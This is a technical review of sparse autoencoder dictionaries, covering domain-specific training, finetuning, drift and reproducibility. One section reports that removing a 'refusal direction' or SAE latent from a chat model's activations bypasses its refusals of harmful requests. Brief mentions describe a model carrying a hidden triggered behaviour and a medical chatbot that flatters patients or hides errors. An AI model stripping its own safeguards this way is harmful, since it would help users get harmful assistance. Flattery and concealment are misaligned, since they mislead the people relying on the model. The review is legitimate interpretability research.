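$R^2$ is the share of the error's variance that the prediction explains. In the toy case, the broad dictionary's error is exactly the symptom component of each activation. A matrix that projects onto the symptom direction predicts this error perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1. In real activations, a high $R^2$ suggests that the dictionary is missing directions it could in principle have learned.

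The last step adds the predicted error to the reconstruction and measures how much of the original activation is still unexplained. Engels and colleagues call this the nonlinear fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx + c)$$

The nonlinear fraction equals $u\,(1 - R^2)$, where $u$ is the share of variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained and $R^2$ is the score for linearly predicting the error vector. This holds if the regression scores weight each activation entry by its variance. For example, if a dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and half of that error is linearly predictable, the nonlinear fraction is 15%.

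Engels and colleagues applied the test to Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, using about 247,000 activations from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations and scored them on the rest. Depending on the dictionary, the regressions predicted 70 to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error vector and 15 to 72% of the variance in the vector itself. To check whether the split between predictable and unpredictable error is meaningful, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the unpredictable, or nonlinear, part reconstructed its data worse and produced less interpretable latents, which suggests that this part contains fewer concepts that the original dictionary has no latent for.

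For the 9B model, O'Neill and colleagues found that both the size of the error and the error vector were less predictable for the medical dictionaries than for Gemma Scope. They conclude that the medical dictionaries had learned most of the linear structure. This interpretation is reasonable, but the comparison requires dictionaries matched on width and L0, because Engels and colleagues showed that the error vector becomes less predictable as either increases. O'Neill and colleagues also don't say whether they used separate data to fit and score their regressions.

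The paper reports a higher nonlinear fraction for the medical dictionaries and treats it as a further advantage. But this fraction is a share of the original activation's variance, so a higher value means that the dictionary leaves more of the activation in error that can't be predicted linearly. For example, if a general dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and a linear prediction of that error has an $R^2$ of 0.6, the nonlinear fraction is 12%. If a medical dictionary leaves 15% unexplained with an $R^2$ of 0.1, the total error halves, but the nonlinear fraction rises to 13.5%. The medical dictionary is still better overall because it has less linear error.

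### Whether the comparison was fair

The paper describes no held-out test set. Training used 49 million of roughly 50 million tokens, and the automatic interpretability evaluation processed 49 million tokens of the same dataset. Memorisation is probably not the main problem, because each token appeared about once in training and, for the 9B model, a dictionary of width 16K has about 117 million weights to reconstruct some 176 billion activation values. Even a held-out sample of the same exam questions would favour the medical dictionaries almost as much, which is the bigger concern.

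O'Neill and colleagues chose the uniform format so that the dictionary would not need many latents for the structure of the text. This makes sense for training, but some of the dictionary's advantage over Gemma Scope, which was not trained specifically on this format, may come from learning how exam questions are laid out. The paper does not include a test on clinical notes or medical journals, which would separate the effect of medical content from that of the format, or a test on general text, which would show how much worse the dictionary performs outside its domain.

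The widths match those in Gemma Scope, and the curves of variance explained compare the two sets across a range of L0 values, so the reconstruction results do not depend on a single mismatched pair. For the 9B model, however, target L0 rises with width, so their effects are hard to separate. For the interpretability scores, the figure caption lists widths of 65K and 32K but does not make clear whether each chart compares dictionaries of equal width.

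### The claim of better interpretability

O'Neill and colleagues used the pipeline of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues to have OpenAI's GPT-4o mini describe up to 1,000 latents. They list ten example latents from a medical dictionary and nine from Gemma Scope, each with an F1 score. This score combines the share of predicted activations that are correct with the share of real activations that the description predicts. The scores average 0.949 for the medical latents and 0.950 for the Gemma Scope latents.

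The two lists differ in subject matter instead. The medical list includes latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations, hair cells in the ear and injuries to the femur. The Gemma Scope list includes latents for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get". A clinician would find the medical list more useful, but it also has a latent for conjunctions and one for words containing "lapse", while Gemma Scope's has latents for medical imaging and for blockages. O'Neill and colleagues don't explain how they chose the examples. They also scored only latents with at least 250 active examples in the medical text, which could exclude Gemma Scope's rarer medical latents and leave mostly latents for common words.

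The stronger evidence is a chart of scores for the wider sample of latents. O'Neill and colleagues say in both the paper and a web summary that the medical latents scored higher, but they give no average or significance test in either. The abstract also mentions human evaluation, but the paper does not describe a procedure for it.

The discussion also states that steering experiments, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by raising or lowering a latent, gave more precise control, but neither the paper nor the web summary reports a steering method or result. The claim about interpretability has some support. The examples show that the medical latents are more specific to medicine, but not that a description of a medical latent predicts its activations any better.

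O'Neill and colleagues matched each Gemma Scope latent to its nearest medical latent and plotted the similarities. They don't report what share of the medical latents had no close counterpart in Gemma Scope. That figure would be a more direct test of whether the medical dictionary contains new concepts, and would indicate how much it added.

### The refusal direction

In a smaller study, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested which of two dictionaries could recover a known direction for refusal. Arditi and colleagues had found that removing this direction from a chat model's residual stream makes the model stop refusing harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues trained both dictionaries on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. One used text from the Pile, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations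 with chatbots. Both dictionaries had 32,768 latents, 400 million training tokens and the same settings, and the researchers put both kinds of text into the model's chat format.

To find the refusal direction, they averaged the activations at the end of 64 harmful instructions, did the same for 64 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. They then passed the same activations through each dictionary and repeated the calculation on the reconstructions. The chat dictionary's version was much closer to the original. It was also far sparser, as it took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to approximate the direction better than a single latent from the chat dictionary.

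The latents that contributed most were also easier to interpret in the chat dictionary than in the Pile dictionary. Two of the chat dictionary's top three were active at the end of harmful requests, and the third at the end of harmless ones. In the Pile dictionary, one of the top three often marked the end of the assistant's own replies, and another was active on line breaks, often in chemistry text. Kissane and colleagues found that, on 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat dictionary's most refusal-like direction from the model bypassed refusals more effectively than removing the best Pile latent, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

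The Pile dictionary's closest latent responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". This resembles the overlapping concepts in the toy example. Text about harm is fairly common on the web, while requests for harmful help are rare, so a latent for harm in general covers much of the rarer concept. Kissane and colleagues offer the same explanation as an intuition, but they did not measure the frequencies.

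They also trained dictionaries on the base model, which has not been through chat training. A base-model dictionary trained on conversations rebuilt the refusal direction better than a chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. Even a dictionary trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, did better than the Pile dictionary.

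This is stronger evidence for the capacity argument than the medical study, because the two dictionaries differ only in their training text and the target was fixed in advance. But it is a preliminary report on one very small model, with one training run per text. Kissane and colleagues did not test whether a much wider general dictionary would have found the concept. The project began when Krzyzanowski noticed that a dictionary from a real release, Gemma Scope, spread the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B over many latents.

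### Narrow text is not always easier to rebuild

Unlike O'Neill and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues tested each dictionary on both kinds of text. They used a small sample of 20 texts of 2,048 tokens.

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.502 |
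| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% | 0.280 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% | 0.616 |

The two dictionaries explain almost the same share of the variance when each is tested on the kind of text it was trained on. The chat dictionary does better on chat text almost entirely because the Pile dictionary explains 5.4 percentage points less of the variance there than on Pile text.

*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) trained dictionaries of width 32K on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with the same sparsity and number of training steps, and tested each on held-out text of its own kind. The dictionary for web text explained 68.0% of the variance, the one for mathematics 66.7% and the one for Python code 71.6%. The mathematics dictionary did slightly worse than the web dictionary, so narrower text does not always make activations easier to reconstruct. Some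 kinds of text are evidently harder to reconstruct than others, regardless of how broad they are. The study did not test the web dictionary on mathematics or code, so it can't confirm the size of the gain in the medical study. Its results do suggest that a large gain over a general dictionary may partly reflect how poorly the general dictionary reconstructs the new text.

### How much domain text is enough

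Koriagin and colleagues also measured how many different activations are needed to train an SAE when each is used repeatedly. With 1.28 billion training tokens, a dictionary of width 16K came within half a percentage point of its best variance explained using 20 million different activations, each repeated 64 times. The number needed roughly doubled with each doubling of width, reaching 160 million at width 128K. At width 32K and with half as many training tokens, the smallest sufficient set they tested was 40 million activations for Python and 80 million for mathematics. These are single runs on one model layer, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

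By this measure, 49 million medical tokens are varied enough for a 16K-wide dictionary and borderline for a 32K-wide one. If the trend continued, a dictionary with a million latents would need more than a billion tokens. The wider medical dictionaries are therefore probably undertrained, and the reported gain may understate what longer training on the same kind of text would achieve. A team with a small corpus can train on it many times, and the extra passes take little compute if the team stores the activations.

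Given the findings of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a second medical dictionary trained on 49 million tokens could contain a rather different set of concepts, even if it reconstructs the activations well. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, trained on far more data and differing only in their random seed, shared just 30% of their latents.

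### What a narrow dictionary loses

Measured by the increase in the language model's loss, the chat dictionary did worse on unfamiliar text than the broader Pile dictionary. On the Pile, the chat dictionary raised the loss by 2.2 times as much as the Pile dictionary did. On chat text, the Pile dictionary raised it by only 1.3 times as much as the chat dictionary did. Chat is still a fairly varied domain, so a dictionary trained on exam questions in one format could do worse.

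Dictionaries appear to transfer more easily to new text within the same domain. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trains SAEs on one medical search dataset and finds that the learned latents remain interpretable on five other medical collections. These SAEs work on embeddings, which summarise a whole text in one vector, and their training also rewards matching queries to relevant documents. The result is encouraging for a hospital that wants to apply one medical dictionary to several kinds of record, but it does not show whether the latents transfer outside medicine.

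Outside its training domain, an SAE still produces a list of active latents, but the list can mislead. On the Pile, the chat dictionary used 71 latents per token, more than the Pile dictionary, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. If an unfamiliar concept overlaps with a direction in the dictionary, the corresponding latent may activate, and a researcher will read a label that describes something else. If the concept overlaps with no direction in the dictionary, it appears only in the reconstruction error. Consistent with this, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) concludes that in image models, the reconstruction objective does not guarantee how latents behave outside the training distribution, and that latents that detect an unseen concept accurately may still cover only part of it.

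The choice of text also limits which concepts the dictionary can contain. A team that wants to examine a medical chatbot might train the SAE on exam questions because they are easy to obtain. These mention plenty of diseases and drugs but include few, if any, conversations in which a chatbot flatters a patient or hides an error, so the SAE is unlikely to learn latents for these behaviours. The team can add examples to the training text once it knows to look for them, though by then it may have enough labelled examples to detect the behaviours with a simple linear classifier. Behaviours that nobody anticipated are harder to cover. An unusually large reconstruction error on new text can indicate that the dictionary is missing something, but someone still has to work out what it is.

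## Adapting a general dictionary to a domain

A released dictionary already has latents for a wide range of text, so a team that starts from one doesn't have to train them again from a small domain corpus. The team can finetune the dictionary by training all of its weights further on domain text, or freeze those weights and train extra latents alongside them. Finetuning fits the domain more closely, but it can damage what the dictionary had already learned.

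### Finetuning on retrieved text

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) developed specialized sparse autoencoders for teams that have only a few examples of the text they care about. A retrieval program uses the examples as a query to find the most similar documents in a large general corpus. The team then finetunes all the parameters of a general dictionary on those documents.

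For physics, Muhamed and colleagues started with a dictionary of width 16,384 for one layer of Google's first-generation Gemma 2B. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and finetuned the dictionary for 1,000 steps. At 4,096 tokens per step, the finetuning used about 4.1 million tokens, less than a tenth of what O'Neill and colleagues used for each medical dictionary. For toxic language, Muhamed and colleagues expanded 4,072 tokens to 5.25 million and trained for 500 steps.

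The control was the same dictionary finetuned on OpenWebText as a whole. At equal L0, the specialized dictionaries damaged the language model's predictions on physics text less than the control did. The original dictionary had also been trained on OpenWebText, so retrieval added no new source of text and only made physics more frequent. The result therefore fits the capacity argument well.

Retrieving documents by meaning, using a vector that summarises each one, worked better than matching keywords. Keyword matching did particularly badly on a second test set of physics instructions instead of papers. Training repeatedly on the small seed set improved the results on papers but worsened them on instructions, which suggests that the dictionary had partly learned the papers' format.

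Since rare concepts count for little in an average loss even within one domain, Muhamed and colleagues also tried a different objective, tilted empirical risk minimisation, which gives more weight to the tokens with the highest loss. If $L_i$ is the usual SAE loss on token $i$ in a batch of $N$, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

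Suppose four tokens have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their average is 2. The tilted loss is 3.67 at $t = 1$ and 4.86 at $t = 10$, and it approaches the maximum of 5 as $t$ grows. At $t = 1$, the token with the highest loss has 95% of the influence on the next weight update, compared with 25% under the average. Muhamed and colleagues used $t$ values of 500 and a billion, which come close to training on only the highest-loss token in each batch.

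The tilted dictionaries had latents for more of the rare physics tokens, and descriptions of their latents predicted activations better than descriptions of the control's latents did. Plain finetuning did not improve the descriptions. However, the tilted dictionaries matched plain finetuning on reconstruction only within a limited range of L0, about 85 to 100 for physics. The objective also doesn't distinguish rare concepts from corrupted text, since both produce a high loss.

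Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether finetuning a dictionary helps with a practical task. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then removed the latents that carried gender and tested the classifier on all four combinations of gender and profession. They finetuned the specialized dictionaries on 8 million tokens, which they retrieved using five example biographies.

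Accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 76.0% with the general dictionaries and 88.5% with the specialized ones. Retraining the classifier after removing the latents raised these figures to 89.0% and 89.5%, so the specialized dictionaries' advantage almost disappeared. The latents to remove were also chosen using labelled data from the balanced test population, which a team with this problem would often not have.

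The gain was much larger when the general dictionaries lacked capacity. When Muhamed and colleagues cut them to an eighth of their width, worst-group accuracy with retraining was 57.1%. Finetuning these small dictionaries raised it to 88.5%.

### Training a second SAE on the error

In their 2025 paper, Koriagin and colleagues leave the general dictionary alone and train a small second SAE to predict what it misses. The second SAE reads the original activation but has the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ as its target:

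$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}})$$

The second SAE's loss is $\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$ plus the usual sparsity term, and the combined reconstruction is $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$. The second SAE has no decoder bias, so it adds nothing on tokens where none of its latents is active.

Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, and trained them on a billion tokens for each domain. They tested the method on Llama Scope and on a dictionary that they had trained themselves for Qwen-2.5-7B. With Llama Scope, variance explained rose from 55.1% to 70.2% on chemistry, from 65.7% to 71.3% on Russian and from 66.8% to 75.6% on United Nations debates. For the Qwen dictionary, they also tried finetuning all the weights on the same number of tokens:

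| Domain | Domain text, unmodified | Domain text, second SAE | Domain text, finetuned | General text, second SAE | General text, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% | 44.8% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 71.9% | 51.7% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 85.0% | 71.9% | 51.5% |

The unmodified dictionary explained 71.9% of the variance on general text. The second SAE preserves this, while finetuning lowers it by 20 to 27 percentage points. But finetuning does clearly better on domain text and uses fewer active latents. A team that will only examine chemistry text has little reason to accept the second SAE's weaker fit there, unless it wants to keep the original latents.

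Much of the benefit seems to come simply from adding latents. When Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 latents directly to the original dictionary and trained only those, variance explained on UN debates was also 77.4%, and on chemistry and Russian it was slightly higher than with the second SAE. The extended dictionaries needed more active latents, for example 71 instead of 62 on Russian, and did slightly worse on general text.

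Separate SAEs are easy to combine. Attaching all three domain SAEs at once reduced variance explained on UN debates only from 77.4% to 77.0%. Insufficient training is a bigger risk. SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced variance explained on general text by up to 31%, presumably because their latents were active where they weren't useful. The paper's main text recommends training on about 200 million tokens, but a figure caption recommends 50 million. The medical corpus of O'Neill and colleagues would be at or below the minimum in either case.

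The method also saves less compute than one might expect from the small number of latents. Running Llama 3.1 8B over a billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, while training a complete dictionary of width 32K on those tokens would take only 1.6 × 10¹⁸.

Training on the error can also make a new latent less accurate for steering. In the earlier example of a rare concept with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a common one, the error contains only the 36% of the rare concept that is perpendicular to the common concept's latent. The new latent learns this part, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the whole concept. It may still activate on the right tokens, but steering with it would push the model in a rather different direction from the concept's own.

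Koriagin and colleagues give some evidence that the new latents are interpretable. Descriptions of the chemistry latents scored 0.75 on detection, compared with 0.67 for a sample of latents from the general dictionary, although each set was scored on its own kind of text. The general latents most similar to a new latent for oxygen in chemical contexts concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. The paper makes this comparison for only five selected latents.

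### From base models to chat models

Google DeepMind made the chat versions in Gemma Scope 2 by finetuning the base-model dictionaries on activations from the instruction-tuned models, so they are adapted to a different model as well as to different text. The prompts came from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

The technical report says the method made training faster and more stable, but it does not give the amount of chat data or figures for the gain over training from scratch or using the base dictionary unchanged. It also says the chat dictionaries "can be directly compared to their PT counterparts", where PT means the base (pretrained) model. This is plausible because the dictionaries share a starting point, but the report's evaluation section does not measure how far the latents moved. The only similar measurement in that section is for a crosscoder built from single-layer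 dictionaries. Its average cosine similarity with the starting directions fell during training but remained fairly high.

Comparing a base latent with its chat counterpart also mixes two changes, because both the model and the text differ. If the latent activates on different tokens, the cause could be the model's chat training, the dictionary's exposure to conversations, or both. Finetuning another copy of the base dictionary on conversations, with activations from the base model, would help separate these causes.

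### Gemma Scope in AI-text detectors

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) made this separation in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of programs that detect AI-generated text. Their detectors are simple classifiers that take the latents of four Gemma 2 2B layers as input. One version uses the unmodified 16K-width Gemma Scope dictionaries. Another uses copies finetuned on the same base model's activations on the detection dataset. For the third, they first finetuned the language model to detect AI text and then finetuned the dictionaries on its activations.

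For general text, they trained for four epochs, or complete passes, on COLING, a dataset with 610,000 English training documents written by people and by 41 language models. The project took 185 GPU hours on Nvidia B200s for 20 dictionaries, one for each of four layers in five settings, including separate runs on academic peer reviews.

They then had a language model describe every latent, and built one set of classifiers from all the latents and another from only those whose descriptions scored above 0.7. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores as percentages. The last three rows show results on text unlike the training data.

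| Test data | Unmodified, all latents | Finetuned, all latents | Unmodified, well-described latents | Finetuned, well-described latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLING, held-out training distribution | 91.4 | 92.6 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| COLING, first new test set | 93.2 | 93.5 | 88.6 | 94.2 |
| COLING, second new test set | 88.9 | 92.2 | 80.9 | 92.2 |
| RAID, a separate benchmark | 92.3 | 91.8 | 89.8 | 91.7 |

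When the classifier can use every latent, finetuning helps on one test set and makes little difference on the others. The advantage grows to as much as 11 points when the classifier can use only latents with reliable descriptions. This second comparison is more relevant to someone who needs to explain the detector's decisions. All versions score almost perfectly on peer reviews, so that dataset can't show which dictionary is better.

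Dugan and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions identify what drives the classifier. They had a language model rewrite documents to remove one described property at a time, then compared the change in the classifier's output with the change implied by the latent's weight. Among well-described latents on COLING, the two changes had the same sign for 80.8% of the finetuned latents and 59.9% of the unmodified ones. On peer reviews, the figures were closer, at 92.4% and 89.2%.

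The most predictive latent in the finetuned dictionary was active on phrases that chatbots use to decline personal questions. In the unmodified release, the most predictive latents were mostly for topics and formats, such as HTML attributes and software licences. These may be accidental features of the dataset.

The third version shows why reconstruction is a poor way to judge these dictionaries. On the finetuned detector model, the dictionaries left only 3 to 5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11 to 15% on the base model. But a classifier built from their well-described latents scored only 75.4 on the second new test set, compared with 92.2 for the finetuned base-model dictionaries. The underlying detector also generalised badly, and its dictionaries reproduced that weakness.

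### What an index number still means

Adding a second SAE leaves the original encoder, thresholds and directions unchanged. Each original latent has exactly the same activation on every token as before, so its published label and any earlier findings about when it activates still apply. Only the new latents need labels. The combined reconstruction does change, so an experiment that replaces the model's activations with it can give a different result.

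New latents can be added to the original dictionary without changing where the old ones are active, if each latent has its own fixed threshold. Under a TopK rule, only the $k$ latents with the largest activations stay active, so a new latent can displace an old one on tokens where the old one used to be active.

After finetuning, latent 4,012 keeps its number, but it may have kept its meaning, become more specific or started to represent something else. Latent 4,012 in a paper that uses the release may therefore represent something different from latent 4,012 in a paper that uses a finetuned copy. An existing label is a reasonable first guess about the finetuned latent, but researchers have to test it again.

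Good reconstruction does not settle the matter. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, explain why with a simplified autoencoder that has no sparsity and a decoder $W$ whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1. It reconstructs $x$ as $WW^{\top}x$. If one rotates the columns by any rotation $Q$, so that $W' = WQ$, then

$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$$

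If two units are rotated by 45 degrees, the reconstruction stays identical, but a concept that was entirely in one unit with a value of 1 is spread over both, with a magnitude of 0.71 in each. A real SAE has less freedom than this, because its latents can't be negative and the sparsity penalty discourages spreading. The argument proves only that latents can change without changing the reconstruction.

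Gupte and colleagues found such a case. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B over five generations, each generation on text the previous one had written, and finetuned the original dictionary on each generation's activations. A parallel series trained on real text served as the control. Finetuning the dictionary largely restored reconstruction. On Pythia, classifiers that could use every latent also recovered, but classifiers restricted to the best one, two or five latents did not, so the information was still present but spread over more latents. On Gemma, the results varied by layer and measure. The language model itself had changed and become worse in these experiments, so finetuning for a new domain on a fixed model may well disrupt the dictionary less.

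### Measuring drift

The simplest measure of drift compares a latent's direction before finetuning, $d_i$, with its direction afterwards, $d_i'$:

$$\cos_i = \frac{d_i \cdot d_i'}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert d_i' \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between a latent's directions before and after adaptation can be computed from the two sets of weights alone. A low value shows that the direction has changed, but a high value is weaker evidence that the latent's meaning is the same. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, dictionaries whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points performed competitively with ordinary ones. A dictionary's performance can therefore change a lot even when its directions stay that close to where they started.

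The direction also says nothing about when the latent activates, which depends on the encoder weights and the threshold. To check this, a team can run both dictionaries on the same tokens. If $A_i$ is the set of tokens on which the latent was active before finetuning and $A_i'$ the set afterwards, their overlap is

$$J_i = \frac{|A_i \cap A_i'|}{|A_i \cup A_i'|}$$

Suppose a latent was active on 1,000 tokens and is now active on 3,000, including 900 of the original ones. The overlap is 900 / 3,100, or 29%. Someone who looked only at the old examples would find the latent active on 90% of them and conclude that the label still fits, although 70% of the tokens it is now active on are new. The correlation between the old and new activation values also takes strength into account. Both measures are worth computing on general text as well as domain text, since a latent can keep its meaning on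 one and change on the other.

Finetuning can change a dictionary's latent activations far more than comparisons of directions or raw activations suggest. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares a language model before and after finetuning with the same fixed dictionary. The cosine similarity between the two versions stayed above 0.96 for raw activations but fell as low as 0.557 for latent activations. *Feature Drift* likewise describes base-model dictionaries that reconstruct a chat model's activations about as well as the base model's, even though individual latents activate on different text.

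Any further training moves the latents somewhat, so measurements of drift need a baseline. A team can finetune a second copy of the dictionary on general text for the same number of steps and subtract its drift. It can then relabel the latents that moved most and test the old labels on a sample of the others. If the team has labelled examples of a concept, the classifiers of Gupte and colleagues, restricted to a few latents, are a useful further check.

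Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues study drift itself in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They finetune an existing dictionary to find out how finetuning a language model changed its features. *Replication Crosscoder Based Stage Wise Model Diffing* repeats this with crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter model that had been given a hidden, triggered behaviour. All the training and experiments took less than an hour on one consumer GPU, so compute need not prevent researchers from measuring drift at this scale.

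### What a team needs to publish

Others can rerun an experiment if the team publishes the adapted weights and the exact name of the starting dictionary, including its layer, site, width and sparsity level. If the starting dictionary was frozen, the team only has to publish the weights it added. For Llama 3.1 8B, 1,024 extra latents take up about 34 MB at 32-bit precision, compared with 1.1 GB for a finetuned dictionary of width 32K.

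Rebuilding the dictionary from scratch requires the domain text, the number and order of training tokens, the random seed, the loss settings and the rule for setting thresholds. If the text was retrieved from a corpus, it also requires the seed examples, the retrieval program and the corpus version. Muhamed and colleagues promised to release their code once the paper was accepted, and Dugan and colleagues provide code and trained models.

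One easily overlooked item is the scale of the activations. Lieberum and colleagues divided the activations by a constant before training Gemma Scope, so that their average squared length was 1, and then folded the constant into the published weights. This is convenient for users, but anyone who finetunes the dictionaries needs the constant back, because the balance between reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty depends on it. If the activations are 100 times longer, the squared error is 10,000 times larger and the same penalty has almost no effect. Dugan and colleagues did not have the constant, so they estimated one for each layer from their own training text:

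$$C = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i \rVert_2^2}$$

A team using different text would get a slightly different value and so train with a slightly different penalty. Gemma Scope 2 also folds its constants into the weights, so teams that finetune it should publish the values they use.

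## Whether a retrained dictionary finds the same latents

SAE training starts from random weights, so a group that follows a published recipe with the same text and settings gets a different dictionary unless it also uses the same seed. The latents come out in a different order, and some have no counterpart in the original. This matters most for a narrow dictionary whose weights the first group never published. It also matters for general releases, because a latent that appears in only one training run may reflect that run's starting weights more than the language model.

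### Matching latents between two dictionaries

Reordering a dictionary's latents doesn't change its reconstructions, so latent 12 in one run normally has no connection to latent 12 in another. Researchers therefore compare latents by the cosine similarity of their directions rather than by number, as in the measure of drift above.

The simplest method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several latents can have the same partner. One-to-one matching allows each latent only one partner and maximises the total similarity across pairs. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility.

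Suppose the first run has perpendicular latents for French, German and numerals. In the second run, latent 1 points halfway between French and German, latent 2 mixes German with numerals, and latent 3 is close to numerals. The cosine similarities are:

| First run | Second run, latent 1 | Second run, latent 2 | Second run, latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.71 | 0 | 0.28 |
| German | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 |
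| Numerals | 0 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the nearest-neighbour method finds a match for all three latents, because French and German can both match latent 1. The best one-to-one pairing is French with latent 1, German with latent 2 and numerals with latent 3, for a total similarity of 2.27. German's similarity is then only 0.60, so only two of the three latents match. With a threshold of 0.8, only numerals match under either method.

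The usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. This is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B would typically have a similarity of about 0.08. But 0.7 is a lenient test of whether two latents mean the same thing. In the example, a latent that responds equally to French and German counts as a match for the French latent.

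Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They match encoder and decoder directions separately, and count a latent as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. If the encoder directions of the French pair had a similarity of 0.5, only the numerals pair would pass.

Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching differ less on real dictionaries than in the example. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of matches with both. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used nearest neighbours in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and their matched latents overlapped by 98% with those from one-to-one matching. Requiring the encoders to agree as well makes the test harder to pass, so percentages from studies with different tests are not directly comparable.

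### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens from the Pile in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. By the strict test, the dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Most pairs were either very similar or had little in common. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from a dictionary with 131,000 latents.

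They then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia. On average, 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. With each added run, fewer of the remaining latents gained a counterpart, and the best-fitting curve for the share still without one levelled off above zero.

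Gerasimov and colleagues measured this likelihood for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of width 16,384 on the residual stream after layer 7 of GPT-2. Each used a billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, in the same order. For latent $i$ in one dictionary, the reappearance rate is the share of the other $N = 95$ dictionaries that contain a close enough direction:

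$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i,\ d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

The inner part finds the most similar direction in dictionary $k$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ counts it if the similarity is at least 0.7. A latent with a counterpart in 57 of the 95 dictionaries has a rate of 0.6.

The average rate was about 75%. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. With 95 comparisons, a stable latent has at least 91 counterparts and an unstable one has at most four. In their comparison of SAE designs, 52% of the latents at these settings were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% fell in between.

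The average of 0.75 looks much better than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but it comes from a different model, a dictionary half as wide and a test that ignores the encoder. The SAE design also makes a large difference. These are results for GPT-2 dictionaries of the same width at similar sparsity:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
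| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. The L1 dictionary is by far the most reproducible but reconstructs the activations worst. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between retrained dictionaries with an L1 penalty than with TopK. JumpReLU, which is used in Gemma Scope and in the medical dictionaries of O'Neill and colleagues, does fairly well on both reproducibility and reconstruction.

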